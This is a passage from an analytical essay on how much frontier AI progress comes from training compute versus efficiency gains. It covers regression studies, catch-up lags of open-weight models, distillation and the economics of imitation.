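Small experiments can't measure everything that matters at the frontier, because some methods help only large models, as Josephson argues, and others help only small ones. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look good only at small scale. Randomly assigning methods to training runs at 10¹⁸ FLOP gives an unbiased comparison only at that scale. To get one at 10²⁵ FLOP, a developer would have to spend a leading model's budget on methods it expects to be worse.

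## How much of the frontier's advance came from efficiency

Nobody has published controlled comparisons at the scale of a leading model, so researchers estimate efficiency gains indirectly. They measure how much the best models improved, estimate how much of that improvement came from extra compute, and attribute the rest to better methods and data. One group finds that efficiency explains almost none of the advance, while others find that it explains half or more. They disagree largely because they treat different models as the frontier and have different estimates of how much compute those models used.

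### A regression on 809 models

Matthias Mertens and colleagues at MIT give compute nearly all the credit in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, most of them open-weight, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. They then fitted

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ C + δ + ν + ε

y is the model's score after a correction for guessing, and the left-hand side is the log-odds of that score. δ is the effect of the model's release period, ν is the effect of its developer, and ε is the remaining effect specific to the model. The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to 69%. Dividing any other effect by β gives the base-10 logarithm of the equivalent multiple of compute, so the release period's effect is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(δ/β).

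Models from the last period (July 2024 to March 2025) have a δ of 0.69 relative to those from the first (October 2022 to September 2023). This is equivalent to 7.5 times the compute, or a gain of about 3.5× a year between the midpoints of the two periods. Mertens's team calls this gain shared progress. Based on the coefficients, it had already reached 7.8× by the middle period and did not grow after that.

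Developers differ by more than this. Compared with small developers' models, Microsoft's get about 60 times as much from their compute and DeepSeek's get 2.3 times as much. The team counts good datasets and teacher models as part of a developer's "secret sauce", so Microsoft's figure is probably high in large part because its Phi models learned from text written by OpenAI's models. Even after these adjustments, the major developers' models at the 90th percentile of efficiency are 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

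The team then compared the best model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, GPT-4.5. It also compared the first model to score 15% with the smallest later model from a major developer that also scored 15%. The table shows how much each source contributed to each change in log-odds.

| Source of the change | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
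| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

In the first comparison, compute alone accounts for more than the whole improvement. The paper also reports that compute explains 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's. The table is a better guide to what drove the advance, because those percentages describe each model's level of performance, not the improvement between them, and because shared progress is defined as zero in the first period.

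In the second comparison, the compute needed for a modest score fell 50×, or about 8,000× if small developers are included. Part of this drop comes from distillation. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and training the result to imitate the original. The recorded 10^21.4 FLOP is enough for only about 100 billion tokens of training at Minitron's size, so it evidently excludes the compute used to train the larger model.

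### Which models count as the frontier

The frontier result rests on a nearly 5,000-fold growth in compute, from 10^23.9 FLOP for Llama 2 70B to 10^27.6 for GPT-4.5. Both endpoints are doubtful. Llama 2 70B was well behind the leading model when it came out. OpenAI had released GPT-4 four months earlier, using far more compute, and GPT-4 is about nine points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

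The figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is much higher than other estimates. *How to update if pre-training is dead* estimates that GPT-4.5 used 100 to 200 times the compute of a DeepSeek R1 model, or 3 to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* assumes ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, which implies somewhat more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* quotes an OpenAI system architect as saying the project was "aiming for another 10x jump". According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, even GPT-5 would have needed only about 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training if OpenAI had kept increasing compute a hundredfold per generation.

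Mertens's team relied on LifeArchitect, Alan Thompson's website about language models, for large closed models whose developers publish no figures. Thompson (2026) explains that an estimate of 2 trillion parameters means roughly 1 to 3 trillion. His token estimates start from the parameter estimate and a typical ratio of tokens to parameters, so doubling a model's assumed size can double its assumed training text and quadruple its estimated compute. Thompson also infers size partly from jumps in scores on benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro. To that extent, the compute figures used in the regression to explain MMLU-Pro scores were themselves based on those scores.

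The team repeated the analysis without LifeArchitect's estimates for closed models and still found that compute dominated. DeepSeek-V3 then becomes the top model of the last period, with a recorded 10^25.8 FLOP. That number fits the 6ND rule only if N includes all of DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters. The model uses 37 billion for each token, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eighteen times less. (The paper's table for this version also gives the total change as 2.5, although the two scores are only 1.8 apart in log-odds.)

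The next table keeps the paper's slope of 0.79 and changes only the compute figures.

| Last model | Training compute (FLOP) | Growth since Llama 2 70B | Share of improvement explained by compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, as recorded | 4 × 10²⁷ | 5,000× | Over 100% |
| GPT-4.5, other estimates | 1–6 × 10²⁶ | 120–710× | 64–89% |
| DeepSeek-V3, as recorded | 6 × 10²⁵ | 80× | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3, parameters used per token | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.9× | 25% |

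Under a more realistic estimate, compute still explains most of GPT-4.5's lead over Llama 2 70B, but only 25% of DeepSeek-V3's. The other 75% is not necessarily a frontier-advancing gain, because DeepSeek was a follower and its training text contained many answers from OpenAI's models.

The slope, β, is uncertain too. It fell to 0.47 when Mertens's team used only the 61 largest models from major developers. Compute would then explain 38% to 52% of the rise to GPT-4.5 on the more realistic estimates, and shared progress would be 51× instead of 7.5×. With all 122 models from those developers, shared progress is only 2.2× and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Random errors in the compute figures tend to flatten the slope and inflate the gains not attributed to compute, so 51× may be much too high. But the 7.5× estimate comes from a sample of mostly small models and may not hold at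 the frontier.

The team also left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because its data did not cover the compute they use while answering. This changes which model ranks highest. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts GPT-4.5 at 2.09 on its capability scale, below o1 at 2.28 and o3-mini at 2.29, both released earlier. Mertens's team says including reasoning models makes frontier progress less dependent on scale, though compute remains the largest factor.

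### Dividing the trend by the slope

Another approach, the residual method, needs only three numbers: how fast the best models improve, how much a tenfold increase in compute improves a model when the methods stay the same, and how fast compute has grown. With both growth rates in orders of magnitude (OOM) a year,

efficiency growth = (yearly rise in capability / rise per OOM of compute) − compute growth

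The first term is how much effective compute would have to grow to produce the observed improvement. Subtracting the growth in actual compute leaves the part due to efficiency, plus anything else the compute figures don't include.

Epoch AI estimates that the leading ECI score has risen by 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. One way to convert that rise into effective compute is to use the Llama families in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, where ten times the compute adds 0.39 units of capability on average. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart on that scale and about 24 points apart on ECI, so one unit equals about 23 ECI points, and ten times the compute adds about 9 points. At that rate, a rise of 14.5 points a year requires about 1.6 orders of magnitude more effective compute each year.

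The right figure for compute growth is less obvious. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says the compute used in the largest training runs had been growing 5× a year. But the largest models were not always the best, and most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, or growth of no more than about 1.55× a year.

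| Slope taken from | ECI points per tenfold compute | Efficiency gain if compute grew 5× a year | Efficiency gain if compute grew 1.55× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 10.6 | 4.7× a year | 15× a year |
| Average of three Llama families | 8.9 | 8.5× a year | 27× a year |
| Llama 3.1 | 6.4 | 38× a year | 120× a year |

The column for 5× growth probably overestimates the leading models' compute and so understates the residual. The other column matches their recorded compute better, but it counts everything missing from the records as efficiency. The figures above 100× are hard to believe. More likely, Llama 3.1's slope is too low for the leading models, or their compute figures leave out a lot.

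Ho's team subtracted each leading model's own compute rather than choosing a single growth rate, which gave the 6× a year described earlier. By the same calculation, the leaders would have gained about 0.3 units a year, or 7 ECI points, with constant compute. The frontier as a whole rose by 0.55 units a year, so efficiency provided slightly more than half of the advance. The 0.3 estimate is loose, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5 units.

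The estimate also depends on the period it covers. Ho's team found that progress at the frontier may have sped up around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. If compute grew 5× a year throughout, the average slope implies that efficiency improved 1.6× a year before that date and 12× a year after it. The acceleration is not certain, because their test for such changes gives false alarms 38% of the time on average. If it was real, an average across both periods would be too high for the first and too low for the second.

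### The 3.5× estimate from time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, apply the residual method to METR's time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Let Y be the time horizon, C training compute and A the efficiency multiplier. If γ is the percentage rise in the horizon from a 1% rise in compute, then

growth of A = (growth of Y) / γ − growth of C

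To estimate γ, the team compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. No one had run METR's tasks on the Qwen models, so the team inferred their horizons from benchmark scores. It measured the Llama models' horizons directly, though less carefully than METR normally does. Meta had trained all the Llama 3.1 models on the same text, so the team replaced each model's compute with the least that would reach the same loss under Hoffmann's formula. One slope then fitted all 30 data points well, and γ came to about 0.45. Ten times the compute therefore makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

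On METR's long-run trend, the horizon doubles every seven months, which is growth of 3.3× a year. Dividing the base-10 logarithm of that growth by γ gives 1.14 OOM of effective compute a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that efficiency supplied 0.55 OOM of this, or 3.5× a year (95% interval 1.9× to 37×), which leaves about 3.9× a year for compute.

This seems to conflict with the 20× a year that Ho's team got from Llama 3.1, but the two slopes agree. Ho's team found that the time horizon is roughly proportional to e^(3.69 × capability). Llama 3.1's slope of 0.12 on the capability scale therefore corresponds to a γ of 0.44, almost the same as the 0.45 from the horizon data. The estimates differ because one uses the trend since 2019 and the other the faster trend since 2023. With compute growth held at 3.9× a year, the choice of trend and slope gives very different answers:

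| Time horizon doubles every | γ = 0.45 (Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5) | γ = 0.62 (average of three Llama families) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.5× a year | 1.8× a year |
| 4 months | 25× a year | 7.4× a year |

The 3.5× estimate is therefore best read as an average over 2019 to 2025. It is useful as a measure of the frontier because METR has tested mostly leading models, and Whitfill and colleagues left out Chinese ones, which removes many followers. Distillation within the leading companies could still affect the estimate. Compute for reinforcement learning could too, because that training lengthens models' time horizons even where the compute records omit it.

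Extra compute also seemed to help the largest models in each family less. If γ is lower at the frontier than in the family data, compute contributed less to the trend and efficiency contributed more. Whitfill and colleagues did not recalculate the 3.5× estimate with a declining slope.

### Later models on the same budget

Comparing models that used the same compute at different dates doesn't depend on the slope. Ho's team chose a reference amount of compute and kept models whose compute was within a factor of about 1.4 of it. They started each group with a model that was at the capability frontier when it came out, then fitted a line through the later models that set capability records within the group. Across 19 overlapping groups, capability rose by 0.1 to 1.6 units a year. The median was 0.4 units, or about 9 ECI points, a year.

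Most of these groups provide little evidence about leading developers, because a model trained with 10²³ FLOP might have been at the frontier in early 2023, but developers who used that amount in 2025 could learn from much stronger models. Around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to GPT-4's scale, the gains were 0.2 to 0.4 units a year, which at the average slope equals an efficiency gain of 3× to 11× a year. The two groups with the most compute, around 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, show gains of 1.2 units a year, but each group has only three models, and they may be the same three.

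The comparison of gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which gave 2× to 5× a year, covers a longer period. Thompson lists gpt-oss-20b with 3.6 billion parameters used per token and 13 trillion training tokens. That gives 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which supports Epoch AI's claim that the two models had similar training compute budgets. Over five years, the yearly gains compound to between 32× and about 3,000×.

GPT-3 led the field in 2020, but gpt-oss-20b was a small model in 2025, when OpenAI had far stronger models that could have written or graded its training material. gpt-oss-20b is also a reasoning model, and Epoch AI matched the two models on training compute, not on the compute used to answer each question. The comparison shows what 3 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute could achieve five years later, when much larger models existed, and the gain could have been smaller without them.

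### GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

On the scale used by Ho's team, GPT-4.5 is 0.49 units above GPT-4 and 0.56 below GPT-5. If GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute, the average Llama slope predicts a rise of 0.39, about 80% of the actual 0.49. The remaining 0.10 corresponds to an efficiency gain of only 1.8× over nearly two years. tmychow also extrapolated from the Llama 3 models and found GPT-4.5 on the trend for its pre-training compute, or slightly above it. For conventional models, Mertens's conclusion is still reasonably well supported even with a much lower estimate of GPT-4.5's compute.

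Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which on the same assumption means less than ten times GPT-4's. If so, compute explains at most 37% of the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The rest implies an efficiency gain of at least 50× over two years and five months, or 5× a year. The minimum is 3.4× a year with Llama 2's slope and 15× with Llama 3.1's.

Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI's focus on post-training. Developers had typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, new methods for training reasoning models made extra post-training compute far more useful. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let developers get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. A model that once cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train would then cost $20 million to pre-train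 and the same $2 million to post-train.

A gain of that kind is real, and leaders can use it without a stronger model, but much of it may happen only once. If reasoning methods supplied a factor of ten between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the remaining minimum gain is about 5×, or 2× a year. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pre-training compute would equal it after eight months. Post-training compute would have grown 100-fold by then, but total compute would only have doubled, so the residual method would count most of the resulting improvement as efficiency. Another tenfold increase in post-training after that would multiply total compute by more than five.

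OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, experiment compute and training data to do so before competitors pulled ahead. GPT-5's score may therefore understate how far methods had advanced, because it does not show the best result possible on GPT-4.5's budget.

Counting other compute, however, would make the efficiency gain look smaller. Epoch AI's comparison covers only the final training run, while OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Some of that paid for the experiments that made GPT-5 possible. OpenAI may also have used larger models to write training text for GPT-5. If GPT-4.5 was one of them and its compute counted towards GPT-5's total, GPT-5 would no longer be the model that used less compute. A substantial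 gain would still remain, because copying GPT-4.5 could not by itself explain GPT-5's much higher score.

### Compute estimates for the models of 2026

These calculations are hard to extend into 2026 because the best-documented models are not the most capable ones. Thompson lists DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 49 billion parameters used per token and 33 trillion training tokens, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 with 32 billion and 30.5 trillion. The 6ND rule gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 5.9 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.6, so both open-weight models, from April 2026, appear to have used less pre-training compute than GPT-4. Using total parameters instead, the mistake that distorts DeepSeek-V3's figure, would raise both estimates more than thirtyfold.

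For closed models, outsiders have to start from guesses about size. Thompson reports estimates by Bojie Li, a researcher at the AI company Pine AI, based on how many obscure facts the models could recall. Li estimated that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 3.2 to 28.7 trillion, and that GPT-5.4 is about a quarter the size of the older GPT-5. The intervals are too wide to show whether OpenAI's models shrank.

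Even knowing a model's exact size would not be enough to calculate its training compute. In Thompson's list, the share of parameters used per token ranges from about a sixth in gpt-oss-20b to a thirty-third in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the amount of training text varies by a factor of 2.5. Combined with the ninefold interval for GPT-5.5's size, these differences leave a more than hundredfold range for its training compute, before any post-training. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* uses benchmark scores to find closed models that may have passed 10²⁵ FLOP. This is a sensible way to find candidates, but compute figures derived from the scores would be as circular as some of Thompson's.

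How much efficiency contributed to GPT-6 Astra's gain depends on its training compute, for which there is no figure. Astra's ECI of 166 is 16 points above GPT-5's, which at the average Llama slope takes about 60 times the effective compute. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need much more training compute than GPT-5. Efficiency contributed about 12× if Astra used 5 times as much training compute as GPT-5, but only 2× if it used 30 times as much.

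## How followers and leaders affect each other

Followers can learn from a leader's new model, and the cheaper models they build as a result can help the leader or take its customers. How long a lead lasts depends on how much less compute the followers have and how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls.

### How long a follower takes to catch up

Suppose a leader reaches a new capability with C FLOP and a follower can afford only a fraction f of that. If the compute needed for this capability falls by a factor of r each year, it is C/r^t after t years. The follower can match the leader once this equals fC, which happens when r^t = 1/f, so

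delay = log(1/f) / log r

| Follower's compute | Delay at r = 3 | Delay at r = 10 | Delay at r = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the leader's | 7.6 months | 3.6 months | 2.8 months |
| A tenth | 2.1 years | 1 year | 9 months |
| A hundredth | 4.2 years | 2 years | 18 months |

A tenth of a leader's compute is a realistic figure for some Chinese companies. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, though the estimate covers all compute, not just training runs.

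The formula keeps the follower's compute budget fixed. If the follower's largest training run also grows by a factor of s each year, log r becomes log(rs). For a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute, when r = 3 and s = 4, the delay is 11 months instead of 25. If training runs stopped growing, followers would therefore take more than twice as long to match a given model, even if methods kept improving at the same rate.

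### The lag of open-weight models

Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025, according to Epoch AI. For each day, Epoch AI found the latest date on which the record holder was not clearly better than the current best open-weight model. This test is lenient, because an open model counts as level if it beats the older one in as few as 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark results. Requiring the open model to score higher raises the lag to six months.

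Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since a public closed model first reached each open model's score on an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. When their weights came out, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Amazon's Ergo 175. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

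According to Epoch AI, Chinese models, whether open or closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. These figures differ from the open-weight figures partly because Meta's Llama models are open but not Chinese.

The lag in cybersecurity seems slightly longer. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports its tests of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Zhipu released in June 2026. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network test weaker evidence because it has few such simulations.

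AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed, but it may widen again. Two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI has seen, and GLM-5.2 had not matched them. CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. By October, Barry put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

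The true lags are probably longer, since ECI may overstate the capabilities of open-weight models and leading companies do not always release their best models. Interconnects AI also notes that standard tests give models a simple setup for coding tasks instead of the software they were trained to work with. This could make the gap look larger or smaller than it is.

### What a lag of four months says about efficiency

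Solving the formula for r gives r = (1/f)^(1/T), where T is the lag in years. A four-month lag implies a catch-up rate of 8× a year if the follower used half the leader's compute, 27× if it used a third, and 1,000× if it used a tenth. If the follower used as much compute as the leader, r cannot be estimated from the lag.

Even when compute figures are available for both models, a single pair gives an unreliable estimate of how fast training efficiency improves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an ECI of 142.0 and took about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. DeepSeek's May 2025 version of R1 matched it 93 days later with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which implies an efficiency gain of nearly 4,000× a year. GPT-5 took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, by an estimate that Epoch AI labels speculative. Kimi K2.6 passed it eight and a half months later with about 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which implies a gain of 31× a year.

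The first rate is absurd because the follower was already the more efficient developer, as with the 30,000× line that began with Grok 3. DeepSeek had finished R1's base model, which accounts for most of R1's compute, two months before Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. Followers work in parallel with leaders, and if a large training run takes about three months, as Epoch AI assumes, a follower four months behind has little time to learn from a release before starting its own run. It can still use the leader's outputs in post-training, which is much quicker.

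The lag also depends on how fast the frontier moves. The average gap in early 2026 was 8 ECI points. At a frontier pace of 14 to 15 points a year, that is a lag of six to seven months, close to the result of the stricter test. If the frontier moved half as fast, the same gap would be a lag of more than a year, although the followers would be no less capable or efficient relative to the leader.

At the average slope of the Llama families, a gap of 8 points corresponds to about an eightfold difference in training compute. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about that far behind if its methods were as good as the leader's, or slightly better. The open-weight lag is therefore compatible with followers only keeping pace with leaders in efficiency.

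### When the leader stops advancing

If the leader stops improving, the followers' gap shrinks month by month. The compute needed to match the leader's capability keeps falling, but imitation can't take a follower past that capability. A follower can overtake the leader only with more compute or with frontier-advancing gains of its own.

This means that more actors acquire a given dangerous capability, while the capability itself stays the same. Suppose that five developers can afford a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and that ten times as many can afford each tenfold smaller run. If the capability first takes 10²⁶ FLOP and the catch-up rate is r× a year, 5r^t developers can train it after t years. After two years, that is 45 developers at a rate of 3× a year and 2,000 at 20×.

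A rate of 20× might not last through a long stall, because followers get the saving from a particular teacher only once. In the earlier invented example, the compute needed fell 30× in the first year and 3× in the second. At those rates, the number of developers would grow from 5 to 150 and then to 450.

Epoch AI describes a more alarming possibility, in which novices can afford to train models that help with bioweapons shortly after leading models gain that ability. The formula suggests a longer wait. A single H100 chip can do roughly 10²¹ FLOP of training in a month, a hundred-thousandth of 10²⁶. Efficiency gains would take more than ten years to close that gap at 3× a year, and nearly four at 20×. Nobody knows whether so little compute could ever be enough to train such a model.

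Once a developer publishes a capable model's weights, anyone who can run the model gains its capabilities without having to train one. The lag of the best open-weight developer therefore matters more than the budgets of all the others. AISI points out that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that nobody can recall the copies. Such models also run on increasingly ordinary hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less. It also lists an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each.

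AISI treats the lag as preparation time, during which defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have unrestricted models of the same strength. If the frontier stalls, defenders lose the advantage of a stronger model once the followers catch up, but they also stop facing new kinds of attack from better models, so their repairs stay useful for longer.

### Distillation inside a leading laboratory

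Leaders also distil their own models. Epoch AI infers from the speed of OpenAI's "mini" models that they plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the larger models OpenAI distilled them from. GPT-5 mini has an ECI of 145.6, against 150 for GPT-5, and human voters preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time. The small models do worse on questions that require recalling facts.

A small model that is nearly as good as a large one can help its developer advance the frontier. Reinforcement learning needs many attempts at each task, and a model with a fifth of the parameters can make five times as many with the same compute. It can also write or grade training text for the next large model with a fifth of the compute. Serving the small model to customers frees chips for experiments. If a company uses 40% of its compute to serve users and moves three-quarters of that work to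 the smaller model, it frees 24% of its total compute.

A hypothetical cycle shows where the frontier moves. As in the earlier examples, reaching each level with the old methods takes ten times as much compute as reaching the one before, and the record is level 25.

| Step | Compute for this step (FLOP) | Level reached | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a large model with the old methods | 10²⁶ | 26.0 | The record rises because of extra compute |
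| Distil it into a model a fifth of the size | 3 × 10²⁴ | 25.8 | Near-record capability takes less compute |
| Train the student with reinforcement learning | 10²⁵ | 26.3 | The record rises once the student passes 26.0 |

The capability frontier moves in the first step and again partway through the third. Distillation doesn't move it directly. The whole cycle takes 1.13 × 10²⁶ FLOP and reaches a level that would have taken 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP with the old methods, an efficiency gain of 1.8×. Counting only the student's compute would give a gain of 15×.

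Distillation still contributes to the 1.8× gain because each reinforcement learning attempt uses less compute on the smaller model. If the developer had applied reinforcement learning to the large model instead, and each attempt had used five times as much compute, the total would have been 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the gain 1.3×.

This assumes that the student learns as much from each attempt as the large model would. On moderately hard problems, the large model might succeed 10% of the time and the student 5%, so the student produces 2.5 times as many correct answers for the same compute. On very hard problems, the rates might be 2% and 0.1%, so the student produces only a quarter as many. The student's advantage of using less compute per attempt can therefore disappear on the tasks that matter most for raising the frontier.

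Public cases show parts of this cycle. In early 2025, a team at Berkeley took the smallest model DeepSeek had distilled from R1, a 1.5-billion-parameter student, and trained it further with reinforcement learning. The resulting model, DeepScaleR, scored 43% on AIME 2024, up from the student's 29%. R1 scored 80%, so the extra training improved the student without advancing the frontier.

DeepSeek used a similar process for its V3.2 model later that year. It trained separate specialists for areas such as mathematics and coding, used them to generate training data, and trained one general model on the result. DeepSeek reported that the general model was slightly weaker than the specialists until further reinforcement learning largely closed the gap. A single model that can do the work of several is useful even if it sets no record in any one area.

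Claims that leading closed models came from the full cycle are mostly conjecture. Ho's team suspects that OpenAI's o3 learned partly from GPT-4.5. If that is right, reinforcement learning or other improvements must explain why o3 scores higher than GPT-4.5 on ECI.

### Less time to earn back the cost

Fast imitation also reduces what a leader can earn from a new model. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop and earns $600 million a month above its running costs until a cheaper rival matches it, and $100 million a month after that. With a nine-month lead, it earns $5.4 billion before the rival arrives. With a four-month lead, it earns $2.4 billion and needs another six months to break even. With a two-month lead, it earns $1.2 billion and needs another eighteen months, by which time customers have probably moved to something better.

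On the same figures, the leader also has a reason to keep investing, since it can charge the higher price again only by releasing a better model. Imitation could therefore lower or raise spending on the frontier, depending on whether the next lead would last long enough for the leader to recover its investment.

Customers have cheaper alternatives. In AISI's tests, tasks that both models always solved cost $15.17 each with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. Chinese models' share of business use on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in July 2026, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese account of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. These figures overstate the leaders' losses because, as Epoch AI notes, most people who use Claude probably don't go through OpenRouter.

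Spending has kept growing despite imitation. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital expenditure by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since GPT-4's release, in line with its earlier projection, while open models stayed only a few months behind. Spending might have grown faster without imitation, however. Cloud companies also earn money by running followers' models, so their spending is an imperfect measure of the incentive to build better models.

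It may also be too early to see an effect. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's annual revenue of more than $65 billion. If they are right, most of the growth in spending came before the open models were serious substitutes.

Some developers have become less willing to publish their weights. Meta moved from the open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark, and Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest Qwen 3.8 model. RedMonk finds that the delay between announcing a model and releasing its weights has generally grown, increasingly for commercial reasons. It suggests one cause may be the lack of a clear way to make money from open models.

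### Limiting what followers can copy

Leaders can protect a lead by keeping their best models private or offering them only to selected customers. Followers then cannot query those models for training data, but the leader gives up revenue. Measured lags also understate the lead, because they start from public release. If a leader holds a model back for three months, its lead is three months longer than the published figure.

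The leader gives up less by hiding the model's reasoning. Followers can still train on the final answers or ask the model to reconstruct its reasoning, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did. But a reconstruction may omit the false starts and corrections that make the original useful. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a report that hidden reasoning had become a problem for DeepSeek by November 2026. In October, Anthropic had described stronger defences against distillation.

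Governments can act too. After Kimi K3's release in July, the White House suggested that it might impose sanctions or ban American companies from using Chinese models, according to @IT. Within days, 235 companies, including Google and OpenAI, had signed a letter against restricting open models. The US Commerce Department later tightened its rules on renting advanced chips in Asian data centres to Chinese companies, and Zhipu reportedly delayed releases because it lacked compute.

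Tom's Hardware says these measures could widen the lag from between three and six months to nine months. Raschka's December figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro doesn't show that widening yet. But Moonshot released the model only weeks after Anthropic announced its new defences, so the defences may have come too late to affect its training.

If the lag grows, its length alone won't show whether chip controls or defences against distillation worked. At a catch-up rate of 20× a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute is about nine months behind. Chip controls that halve the follower's compute would extend the lag to a year, and so would defences against distillation that halve the catch-up rate to 10×.

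## Projecting the frontier under flat compute without catch-up gains

If compute stops growing, leading developers lose one of their two sources of progress and have to rely on the other, efficiency gains. Estimating how fast they would then advance requires a rate for frontier-advancing efficiency gains. A forecaster who uses a catch-up rate instead can conclude that a plateau in compute would barely slow the leaders.

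### Three meanings of flat compute

Suppose a developer's compute has been growing 5× a year, and it used 10²⁷ FLOP in the past year, including 10²⁶ for its largest training run. Flat compute from then on could mean any of three things.

The largest run could stay at 10²⁶ FLOP. Each new flagship model would then get no more training compute than the last, although the developer could still buy chips for experiments and for serving customers.

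If the developer kept all its chips busy and never added or replaced any, its yearly compute use would stay at 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest run could still grow for a while by taking a bigger share of that compute. Raising the share from 10% to 50% would make the run five times as large, equal to one more year of growth at the old rate, but would leave less compute for everything else.

If yearly compute use stays constant, the total compute used so far keeps growing, from 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP at the start of the plateau to 6.25 × 10²⁷ five years later. The total would stop growing only if the developer stopped training altogether. The developer could then improve its existing models only through better prompts, tools and other methods that involve no training.

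### Longer waits for chips and data centres

Compute growth could slow because each expansion takes longer to build than the last. Epoch AI estimates in an essay on lead times that every tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year between planning a model and deploying it. A developer can rent up to $30 million worth of chips almost immediately, and buying up to $1 billion worth takes about half a year. A $3 billion investment requires a new data centre, which takes one to two years to build, and $300 billion would require new chip factories, which take four to five years. Investors also want to see what one expansion earns before they fund the next.

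OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and this stock was growing 2.2× a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay this to about 2035, which implies average growth of about 1.5× a year. The largest training runs could keep growing 5× a year for another year or two as developers devote a larger share of their chips to them. The delays are uncertain, since determined companies can build quickly, as xAI did when it finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

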